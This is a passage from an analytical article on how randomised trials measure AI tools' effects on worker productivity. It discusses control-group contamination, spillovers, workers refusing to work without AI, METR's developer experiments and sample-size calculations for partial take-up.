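| Nobody uses AI | 4 | 40% | 10 |
| 10% obtain the tested tool | 3 | 30% | 10 |
| 30% use a public chatbot that adds 6 units | 2.2 | 40% | 5.5 |
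| Everyone gains 1 unit from treated colleagues' work | 3 | 40% | 7.5 |

When control workers obtain the tested tool, the ITT effect shrinks. Dividing it by the first stage still gives the correct effect of use if the firm knows that 10% of control workers use the tool. If the firm doesn't know this, it divides by 40% and gets 7.5, the same figure as in the last row, so it can't tell from the estimate alone which problem occurred.

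When workers can also use a public chatbot, the calculation estimates the effect of using the company's tool instead of whatever they would otherwise have used. Assume that the 30% are people who would switch to the company's tool if they had it. They would gain only 4 units by switching, while the other 10% who take up the tool would gain the full 10, so the average is 5.5. Redefining use as "any AI" is worse, because it attributes the gains from switching to the few people who started using AI. The first stage falls to 10%, and the estimate rises to 22.

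### A company tool against whatever workers already use

The trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot ran while public chatbots were spreading. Dillon and colleagues cite surveys in which 41% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, and 24% of all American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024. Their own data cover only Copilot use. Access to Copilot saved workers 1.3 hours a week on email, which is therefore the effect of adding Copilot to the tools they already had.

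It has since become harder to keep control groups from using other AI tools. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, provide them or offer training, about 40% of workers had used one for work, but only 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Employers in the first group had not necessarily forbidden chatbots. Still, a control group drawn from their workplaces would look heavily contaminated if any past use counted, but almost clean if only daily use did.

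Surveys about unapproved AI tools give widely varying numbers, partly because they ask different questions. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a 2025 Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 American employees, in which 59% used AI tools their company had not approved. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports on Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, in which between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, in which 76% used AI tools they had found themselves. But 52% said their employer supplied no tools or only free public ones, so many of them may not have been breaking any rule.

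An MIT study covered by Fortune (2025) found that employees at over 90% of companies regularly use personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies have bought official subscriptions. These figures count companies, so they are weak evidence of how many members of a control group would use such tools. There is also evidence of workers avoiding AI. In a WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees, reported by Fortune (2026), 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand.

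These percentages make it unsafe to assume that a control group in an office today works without AI, but they cannot replace measuring AI use in the trial itself.

For a firm deciding whether to buy a licence, a control group with ordinary access to chatbots is the right comparison, because the firm's staff will have that access either way. But it makes trials from different years hard to compare. In the example, the ITT effect falls from 4 to 2.2 as chatbots spread, although the company's tool is as good as before. Contamination can also hide harm. If a tool makes some workers worse at their jobs and their counterparts in the control group use something similar, both groups do worse and the difference between them looks small.

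The Alibaba trial that Ni and colleagues analysed comes closer to a comparison with no AI. A control agent could have consulted a chatbot on her phone, but she would have had little time to do so with two or three customers waiting.

### Detecting hidden use: the education-gap experiment

Most trials either ignore AI use in the control group or ask people about it afterwards. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* infers this use from what people did on screen. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina completed an office task online. Each read an email from a fictional boss and a report with a table and a chart, then wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The treatment group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 in the same window as the task.

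Access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people who had completed less than half of a degree or other course after secondary school, and by 0.83 among those who had completed more. The gap between the two education groups was 0.55 standard deviations in the control group and 0.14 in the treatment group.

Treated participants could choose whether to use the assistant, and 84% did. The researchers told everyone not to consult outside sources. Their software recorded whether people left the page and saved a copy of the draft every minute. During the task, 31% of the control group and 19% of the treatment group left the page. People leave a page for many reasons, so the researchers required further evidence before counting a control participant as an AI user. They found direct signs, such as emojis, bullet points or pieces of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of the control group.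 Another 7% had a draft that grew by more than 75 words between one copy and the next, which brought the total to 13%.

The first stage is therefore 84% − 13% = 71 percentage points. Access raised scores by about 1.01 standard deviations on average across the two education groups, weighted by size, so the effect of use is about 1.01 / 0.71 = 1.4 standard deviations. The researchers report only the effects of access, which don't rely on the 13% figure. The next table shows how much the effect of use depends on that figure.

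| Who in the control group used AI? | Share | First stage | Effect of use (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Those with direct signs | 6% | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Those with direct signs or a jump in word count | 13% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| As above, corrected for users with small jumps | 16% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Everyone who left the page | 31% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The 16% comes from the way the researchers chose the threshold. Among treated participants who used the assistant, a quarter never had a jump of more than 75 words. If the same is true of AI users in the control group, the word-count rule detects only three in four of them. The rule flags 12% of the control group, which implies a true share of 12 / 0.75 = 16%. It may well miss more than a quarter of users, because control participants had been told not to use AI and so had a reason to paste less of it. The true share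 could even exceed 31%, since someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it in would never have left the page.

This method can also flag participants who didn't use AI. Someone who wrote her reply in a word processor and pasted it in would have left the page and produced a large jump in word count. Ordinary typing is less likely to be mistaken for AI use. Among treated participants who didn't use the assistant, the median largest jump was 28 words, compared with 198 among those who did.

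Failing to count an AI user in the control group makes the first stage look too large and the effect of use too small. Failing to count one in the treatment group does the reverse, as in the earlier example of a log that missed half of the users. This experiment could contain both errors, because the researchers measured use differently in the two groups. They counted treated participants as users only if they used the built-in assistant, but some of the 16% who ignored it may have left the page for ChatGPT. Applying the control group's detection rule to that 16% would make the two groups' rates of use more comparable.

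The tools also differed. The built-in assistant already had the report, whereas control participants had to supply it to an outside chatbot. If that disadvantage worsened the outcomes of the 13% by half a standard deviation each, it accounts for 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065 standard deviations of the effect of access, and the effect of use among compliers is about 1.3 standard deviations instead of 1.4.

Hidden use seems unlikely to explain why people with less education gained more. The first stage was 70% for them and 71% for the others, so the estimated effects of use are 1.77 and 1.17. For the effect in the more educated group to reach 1.77, its first stage would have to be 47%, which means that 39% of its control members used AI instead of the estimated 15%. The difference between the two effects, 0.60, is larger than the control group's education gap of 0.55, but this doesn't show that universal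 use would reverse the gap. The effects apply only to compliers, while the 0.55 describes the whole control group, including those who secretly used AI.

Control participants have more opportunities to use AI unnoticed in an office than during a 20-minute task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, warns that control participants may use commercial AI after hours. They may also encounter AI unintentionally, because search engines now include it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking use with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. These methods record more than word counts do, but only on devices the firm monitors.

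### Why dividing by the first stage does not repair spillovers

The LATE calculation subtracts control workers' use of the tested tool, but it has no term for control workers who use nothing and are affected anyway. Let p be the share of treated workers who use the tool when no control worker does, g their average gain from it, and s_T and s_C the average spillovers on the treatment and control groups. Then

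ITT effect = p × g + s_T − s_C,

and dividing by the first stage, p, gives

g + (s_T − s_C) / p.

Dividing the ITT effect by the share of users magnifies any error from spillovers. If that share is 40%, a spillover of 1 unit on the control group alone shifts the ITT effect by 1 unit and the estimated effect of use by 2.5 units.

Spillovers that help the control group make the tool look less effective. In the guidelines' example, a treated employee shares AI-generated templates with untreated colleagues. If the templates add 1 unit to each control worker's output, the estimated effect of use is 7.5 instead of 10. If treated workers gain just as much from each other's templates, the two spillovers cancel and the estimate returns to 10. That is the correct effect of a worker's own use, but it leaves out the extra unit that everybody received.

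Harmful spillovers on the control group make the tool look better than it is. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a survey of American desk workers in which 38% said they had received "workslop", or poor AI-generated work, and dealing with it took an estimated 3.4 hours a month. If treated workers save time by sending workslop to control workers, the difference between the groups includes both the senders' saving and the recipients' loss. If each control worker loses 1 unit this way, the ITT effect rises to 5 and the estimated effect of use to 12.5. Asking control workers about workslop may not help much, since recipients do not always know that AI was involved.

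Competition has the same effect. Suppose two salespeople share a list of customers and would each make 50 sales without AI. If one of them uses an AI tool to reach customers sooner, she might make 55 sales and her colleague 45. Comparing the two would show a gain of 10 sales, even though the firm's total is still 100. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* raises a related concern about its trials in online retail, where purchases by treated customers could change the search results that control customers see.

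Sometimes the spillover may be larger than the direct benefit. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) is an experiment with negotiation games in which some players had access to an AI delegate that could make proposals for them. In games where the delegate was available, players who never used it still did 21.6% better than players in games without AI. They also did better on average than those who used it, presumably because they received better offers. Comparing users with non-users in the same game would therefore suggest that the delegate was useless. The non-users chose not to use it, so some of their advantage may reflect existing differences between them and the users, but the comparison with games without AI points to a shared gain.

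The direction of a spillover is not always clear. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) finds that using language models for work tasks reduces people's intentions to ask colleagues for help. If treated workers interrupt their control colleagues less, the control group gets more done, which makes the tool look less effective. But control workers who used to learn from those conversations may be worse off in the long run.

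Researchers might try to avoid spillovers by dropping control workers who have treated colleagues. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), an observational study of researchers, similarly removed comparison authors with links to co-authors who wrote with AI. The study acknowledges that the remaining authors are probably less well connected in general, so a change in the result may reflect the change in the sample. In a firm, the workers without treated colleagues may be those who work alone.

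### Randomising whole teams

Randomising whole teams keeps spillovers within a team out of the control group and measures something closer to the effect of a full rollout. Suppose that the 40% of workers in equipped teams who use the tool gain 10 units from their own use, and everyone in those teams gains 1 unit from colleagues' use. The ITT effect is 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 5 units per worker, which is the figure the firm needs if it plans to equip every team. Dividing by the 40% adoption rate gives 12.5, but users gain 11 and non-users gain 1.

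Randomising teams instead of individuals makes the estimate less precise, especially when teammates' results are similar. With teams of m people and a correlation of ρ between teammates' results, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 1,000 workers in teams of ten, a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.9, so the trial is about as informative as one that randomises 530 individuals. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent falls to about 180. An analysis that treats the 1,000 workers as independent will produce a confidence interval that is too narrow. Randomising teams also doesn't fully prevent the control group from learning from AI users, because people change teams and can share prompts across them.

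A two-layer design can measure spillovers instead of just containing them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used one in a month-long trial at a Chinese hospital with more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They first randomly assigned physicians to an exposed or an unexposed group. A random half of the exposed physicians' patients then got access to a chatbot before their appointment, and nobody else did. Among patients of the same physician, access lowered the chance of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. With take-up of 17%, the estimated effect of use was a 27-point reduction.

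Chen and colleagues tested whether talking to patients who had consulted the chatbot changed how physicians prescribed to others. Among patients without access, they found no difference in prescriptions between those who saw exposed physicians and those who saw unexposed ones. But only half of an exposed physician's patients had access and only 17% of those used it, so about one patient in twelve arrived with the chatbot's advice. Chen and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to that level of exposure. A firm could copy the design by leaving some teams without the tool, giving it to half the members of the others, and comparing the workers without it in both kinds of team.

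The Copilot trial has no such comparison. Splitting its sample by the share of colleagues who have Copilot tests whether the tool is more useful to people whose colleagues also have it. The split can't show whether control workers benefited from those colleagues, because a benefit that reached treated and control workers equally would cancel out when the two groups are compared within each half of the sample.

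### Control workers who know what they lack

A control worker may change her behaviour just because she knows that others have the tool. The guidelines distinguish *resentful demoralisation*, in which control workers become discouraged and try less hard, from *compensatory rivalry*, in which they work harder to prove they can keep up. In the example firm, control workers produce 94 units on average and treated workers 98. If discouragement lowers the control average to 92, the ITT effect rises to 6 and the estimated effect of use to 15. If rivalry raises the control average to 96, the two estimates fall to 2 and 5. As with spillovers, dividing by the first stage makes the error larger.

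The way participants are paid probably affects whether the control group resents lacking AI. The education-gap experiment ranked participants for payment only against others in the same treatment and education group, so nobody lost money for lacking the assistant. Completion rates were similar, at 66% in the control group and 64% in the treatment group, so there is no sign that control participants gave up more often. However, some may have finished with less effort, and a single 20-minute session leaves little time for resentment to develop. Control workers would have much more reason to feel cheated if their firm ranked them against treated workers for bonuses over six months.

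Some people in the control group may not want the tool. When the education-gap researchers offered control participants a look at the assistant afterwards, only 62% were interested. Fortune attributes some workers' avoidance of company AI to fear of what will happen if it works too well, and workers with that fear may be relieved to be in the control group. Among those who do want the tool, frustration can lead to contamination, as when developers in Microsoft's control group asked for GitHub Copilot. It can also lead to refusal, since some developers now decline to work without AI.

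A firm can look for demoralisation or rivalry by comparing control workers with similar staff in offices that have not heard about the trial. If control workers' output changes when the trial begins and the other offices' output doesn't, the control workers may be reacting to the trial. Helpful or harmful spillovers would produce the same pattern, so the firm would also need to know how much contact the control workers had with treated colleagues.

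## What happens when workers refuse or avoid the condition without AI?

The Microsoft developers who asked for GitHub Copilot while in the control group stayed in the experiment. People who dislike working without AI can also decline to join, withhold tasks they want to do with AI, or leave a task unfinished when it is randomly assigned to be done without AI. Researchers can try to detect secret AI use by control workers and correct the first stage, but they have no data from people and tasks that never enter the experiment.

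Workers may choose whether to join and which tasks to submit before randomisation. The comparison is still fair, but it covers only those people and tasks. If workers choose which tasks to finish after randomisation, the comparison itself can become unfair because the two groups no longer differ only by chance.

### How withholding two tasks halves the effect

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours and the other two take 4. In an experiment, a coin toss for each task will decide whether she may use AI. She doesn't want to risk working 10 hours on something she could finish in 4 with AI, so she leaves those two tasks out of the experiment.

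| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| The eight she submits | 80 | 72 | 10% |

The ITT effect is a 10% saving, which is correct for the eight tasks but half the effect on all her work. If she always uses AI when the coin flip allows it, and only then, the first stage is 100% and the LATE is also 10%. If she uses it on only 80% of the allowed tasks and the ITT effect falls to 8%, dividing by 0.8 still gives 10%. Dividing by the first stage corrects for submitted tasks on which she didn't use AI, but not for tasks she never submitted. Recruiting thousands of programmers like her would only narrow the confidence interval around 10%.

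A programmer who refuses ever to work without AI is an always-taker. If she joins the experiment and uses AI when assigned to work without it, she reduces the first stage, which is the difference in AI use between the two groups. If she doesn't join, compliance looks perfect. Researchers can't estimate AI's effect on her in either case, but they can detect that such workers exist only if they join.

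Now suppose she submits everything, and AI saves 20% on every task. Half of her tasks would take 5 hours without AI and half would take 15, so the averages should be 10 hours without AI and 8 with it. If she abandons half the long tasks when AI is forbidden, the no-AI tasks she finishes average (2 × 5 + 15) / 3 = 8.3 hours, and the measured saving shrinks to 4%. If she abandons all the long ones, AI appears to make tasks take 60% longer. Comparing tasks of the same expected length would solve this, but not if she gives up on tasks that turn out harder than she expected.

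### Sixteen developers in early 2025

METR had little trouble with developers refusing or avoiding work without AI in its first experiment, which *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes. METR approached active contributors to large open-source projects. Fifty-one expressed interest through a form, and 16 took part. On average, the participants had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

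Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, ideally in pieces of no more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR randomised the tasks only after the developers had made these forecasts. The developers had committed to finishing all their assigned tasks, in any order. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

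The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The estimate comes from the regression

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast for that task without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Including the forecast makes the estimate more precise, and it also corrects for an unlucky draw. The developers had expected the AI-allowed tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others, and a simple ratio of average times would have shown a 34% increase.

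Compliance was good. METR labelled a sample of screen recordings and found that developers prompted no AI model in 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and used AI in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden. The difference in AI use between the two conditions (the first stage) was therefore about 78 percentage points. Dividing the logarithmic effect by this difference implies that using AI increased task time by 25%. This estimate is rough, partly because it ignores AI autocomplete, which developers had on for the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks.

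#### Could unfinished tasks explain the slowdown?

Developers failed to finish 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI-allowed ones. They deliberately dropped another 24, including 11 that proved too hard. Becker and colleagues asked the developers about these tasks, reviewed the tasks by hand and concluded that the assignment had not influenced the decisions. They also repeated the analysis with only the developers who had no unfinished or dropped tasks, and again found a slowdown, of 21%. This check offers limited reassurance because it selects developers by something they did after random assignment, as regrouping workers by compliance does.

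The split of 136 AI tasks to 110 no-AI tasks could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.10), but workers may also have dropped more of the no-AI tasks. If all 24 dropped tasks had been no-AI tasks, the original assignment would have been almost exactly even, at 142 to 141. Even then, the dropped tasks would have had to take about 2.6 times as long as comparable finished ones to account for the whole slowdown. Dropped tasks may therefore have exaggerated the slowdown, but they probably don't explain all of it.

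### Fifty-seven developers in late 2025

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first experiment, and submitted more than 800 tasks. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools.

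| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference between them is only about as large as its standard error. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, because it is a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent. But the −18% estimate covers only the ten developers who agreed to come back.

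More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep participants. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. The developer in that example would earn $1,000 for doing the task without AI and $100 for doing it with AI, but would have to work 18 more hours without it. In a later survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of how much people value AI, since nobody had to pay and a language model had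 estimated the salaries.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of the code, tests or documentation differed between the two conditions, so even completed tasks were not always equivalent.

#### How long does a task take when an agent does it?

Developers also found it hard to record their time when they did something else while an agent worked. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, turns to an unrelated task for 40 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Without AI, the task would have taken her 40 minutes. AI appears to halve the time if she records only the 20 minutes she spent instructing and checking, and to increase it by half if she records the full hour. If she also monitored the agent for half of the 40-minute wait, she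 spent 40 minutes on the task in total, so AI saved no time.

Working on several tasks at once hardly affected the time measurements in METR's first experiment. Developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI output. On tasks where METR could compare developers' own time records with the length of their screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the former and 25% by the latter. Screen recordings are less useful when they show a developer working on three tasks at once.

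Amy Deng of METR (2026) tried a different rule for counting working time in an analysis of coding-agent transcripts. Deng divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, no matter how many agents were running. This avoids counting the same minutes twice, but it misses time spent reading output without replying. Deng also suspects that experiments in which developers do one task at a time understate what AI can do, because they exclude the gains from running several agents at once.

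### Is the measured saving a lower bound?

METR argues that the estimates are likely a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers, because the missing people and tasks are those with the highest expected gains. This holds only if expected gains are related to actual gains, which is not obvious given that developers in one experiment expected AI to save them time but took longer with it.

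There is evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most. In the first experiment, they were wrong about the average effect but roughly right about how it varied between tasks. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks for which they had forecast the largest savings, and it slowed them down most on those for which they had forecast the smallest. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a similar pattern in the second dataset. AI saved 12% on tasks for which the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This adds only a little support, because TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference.

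The argument is weaker for people who stay away, since they may value AI for reasons other than speed. After the first experiment, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed most of them down, and some said working with it took less effort. One developer in the second experiment compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer could have meant that AI saves a lot of time or that it makes work more comfortable.

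Lower pay might even have biased the estimate upwards. It would be most likely to deter developers with well-paid alternatives, who may also be the most expert, and in the first experiment AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Differences in quality and the difficulty of recording time could bias the estimate in either direction.

METR also suggests that the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but the bias could still be large if AI saves much more time on the withheld tasks. For example, the estimated saving for new developers was 4%. If withheld tasks made up a tenth of their work, measured in the hours it would take without AI, and AI cut those tasks from 20 hours to 2, the overall saving would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90% = 12.6%. If they made up a fifth, it would be 21%. The experiment didn't measure how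 much work developers withheld or how much time AI would have saved on it.

TFD made a rough correction by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most, who saved an estimated 25%. This raised the saving from 6% in the whole sample to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high figure and doesn't offer the result as a best guess. Half is a high figure for missing tasks, because the 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. Correcting only for the missing tasks gives a saving of about 10%.

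METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, at least for the tasks these developers now do. But chance alone could have produced the estimated 4% time saving, and the confidence interval includes a 9% increase in time even for the tasks they submitted. Calling the estimate a "lower bound" therefore does not mean that AI saved them at least 4% of their time.

### Should the withheld tasks count?

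Some of the missing tasks may be ones that nobody would do without AI. If a developer spends two hours with AI on a tool that would have taken 20 hours to build by hand, she has saved 18 hours only if she would otherwise have built it. In May 2026, a note on task substitution by METR (2026) distinguished gains on *old tasks*, the mix people chose before they had AI, from gains on *new tasks*, the mix they choose once they have it. In a companion paper, METR defines the two as

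gain on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰ and gain on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹,

where t⁰ and t¹ are the times each kind of task takes without and with AI, x⁰ and x¹ are the numbers of each kind that people do before and after they get it, and the sums run over all kinds of task.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. A document takes her an hour with or without AI, and a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Before AI she completes 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. That work would take 4.8 hours with AI, so her gain on old tasks is 8 / 4.8 = 1.67. With AI she completes 4 of each a day, which would have taken 24 hours before, so her gain on new tasks is 24 / 8 = 3. If the value of her work is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests, it rises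 by a factor of 2.24.

The gain in value lies between the other two because the first measure does not account for her freedom to do more of the work AI has made faster, and the second counts every additional pull request as worth the five hours it would once have taken. An experiment that included every task developers now choose would therefore overstate the gain in value, and one that omits some of the tasks where AI helps most could come closer to it. METR thinks both of its experiments probably sampled a mix between old and new tasks, so it is hard to say which of these gains they measured.

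The ordering also depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and dividing their time accordingly. The developers in the first experiment did not know this. People who overestimate AI may move towards tasks where it helps less than they think, and the gain on new tasks could then be smaller than the gain on old ones.

### What could replace the experiment?

METR's February update lists six alternatives, and several have since produced results. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people comply. This addresses the reason people refuse, but it gets more expensive as AI improves, because the extra time a developer spends on each no-AI task grows. A day or two of well-paid work is also a poor test of large projects, where agents may save the most time.

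If developers were randomised instead of tasks, they wouldn't have to guess which of their tasks they would have to do without AI. But anyone assigned to work without AI would have to do so for the whole study, and those who care most about AI would be the first to leave. METR acknowledges this, and notes that the design also has less statistical power. The second experiment would have randomised 57 developers instead of more than 800 tasks.

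Observational data avoid refusal because nobody has to give up AI. Deng's analysis covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR employees in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person. The transcripts contain only tasks for which people chose to use AI, so selection works in the opposite direction from the experiment. In a small sample that Deng checked, about 47% of one employee's estimated no-AI time was for work that person would not have done without AI. Deng therefore treats the factors as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. The experiment and the transcripts cover different people, so they do not reliably bracket the true gain, and a range from a few per cent to thirteenfold is too wide to be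 of much use.

The research organisation Epoch AI applied the same approach to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of their working days, contributors produced more than an experienced developer could in 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by three AI models. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to infer productivity from the amount of code alone. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, and others at METR dispute its assumptions and conclusion.

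Questionnaires cost little to run and can reach people who would never join an experiment. In METR's survey, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was asked, and their speed by 3. However, only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the first experiment showed that such impressions can be far from measured times. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

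METR also builds tests for AI agents working alone. No workers take part, so none can refuse, but the tests measure what an agent can do, not how much it helps people. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code by recent agents that passed one popular benchmark's automatic tests.

The last alternative is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't hold back tasks they would rather do with AI. Participants could still refuse to work without AI, but everyone had it in METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached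 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This removes the main reason for staying away. A firm choosing between two assistants could use the same design, but the 1.8 is the gain from replacing one model with another on a single task that the researchers chose. It can't be compared with the 19% or the 4%, because we can't tell from either group how far people would have got in eight hours without AI.

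## How can an experiment be designed so that partial use does less damage?

When Microsoft first invited developers to use GitHub Copilot, 8.5% of the treatment group signed up, and reminders later raised this to 42.5%. To detect a given effect on users, a trial with 42.5% use needs about 5.5 times as many workers as one in which everyone uses the tool, and a trial with 8.5% use needs about 138 times as many. Later analysis cannot make up for a shortfall that large, so firms have to plan for low use before the trial starts.

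### How many more workers does a trial need?

J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, gives the standard formula for the number of workers N needed to detect a difference d between two groups:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (P(1 − P) × d²),

where σ is the standard deviation of output and P is the share of workers in the treatment group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 0.84 and z₂ is 1.96.

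If use raises output by g and the first stage is p, the groups differ by d = p × g. Substituting this into the formula gives

N = (number needed with full use) / p².

Suppose a tool raises users' output by 0.3 standard deviations and the two groups are equally large. The trial needs about 350 workers with full use, 1,930 at 42.5% and 48,300 at 8.5%, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of p. One sentence in J-PAL's guide states that it is inversely proportional to p, but the guide's formula uses the square, and so does its example, in which the sample must be four times as large when half the treatment group takes part.

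The calculation assumes that non-users gain nothing, that output varies equally in both groups, and that the effect on users stays the same whatever share of workers use the tool. The last assumption fails if the people with most to gain are the likeliest to use it. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie shows that the ITT effect then has a second term, which amounts to

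ITT effect = p × μ + ρ × s × √(p(1 − p)),

where μ is the average gain if everybody used the tool, s is the standard deviation of individual gains, and ρ is the correlation between gains and use. If μ and s are both 10 units, 40% of workers use the tool and ρ is 0.5, the ITT effect is 6.4 units instead of 4, and the trial needs about 60% fewer workers. In McKenzie's simulation, cutting take-up from 100% to 50% lowers the chance of detecting an effect from 99.7% to 64.7% if gains and take-up are unrelated, but only to 90.4% if people sort themselves perfectly. McKenzie still advises planning with the simple rule, since people often don't know what they would gain. Badly managed firms, for example, may not realise that they need management training.

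These formulas apply to tests of the ITT effect. Bansak (2016) warns that a test of the LATE can have substantially different power, because its power also depends on how output differs between compliers, never-takers and always-takers. Researchers rarely know these differences in advance, so Bansak derives bounds on power that require only the sample size, the first stage and the effect in standard deviations (*A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects*).

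Recruiting more workers is one way to make up for partial use. The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* also suggests measuring output more often, encouraging use, and restricting the trial to people likely to take part. Firms can easily measure output more often because they already have past performance records. If output before the trial has a correlation of 0.7 with output during it, adjusting for earlier output roughly halves the number of workers needed.

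### Training and reminders

Microsoft's reminders multiplied the first stage by five, which cut the required sample by a factor of 25. But Microsoft sent them more than five months into the trial, and the control group got access about two months later. Sending them in the second week would have given the researchers many more weeks of data with the larger first stage.

The drawback is that encouragement becomes part of the treatment. Suppose a training course raises use from 40% to 60%, and also raises every attendee's output by 1 unit, whether or not they open the tool. If the whole treatment group attends and each user gains 10 units from the tool, the ITT effect is 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7. Dividing by 0.6, the share who use the tool, gives an estimated gain of 11.7 units per user instead of the true 10.

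If the firm would train everybody at launch anyway, this matters little, because the 7 units are the effect of the tool with its normal introduction. An experiment that gave access without training couldn't measure that effect. A firm that wants to isolate the tool's effect can teach general skills to both groups and give only the treatment group the instructions for the software. It could also randomise the tool and the training separately, creating four groups. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times the sample needed to test a main effect.

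### Randomising only among willing users

A firm can invite applications and randomise access among the workers who apply, instead of trying to persuade reluctant ones. If 40% of workers are willing and all of them use the tool when they get it, the trial in the earlier example needs 350 applicants, which would take a workforce of about 870. Randomising access among all workers would require about 2,180 of them.

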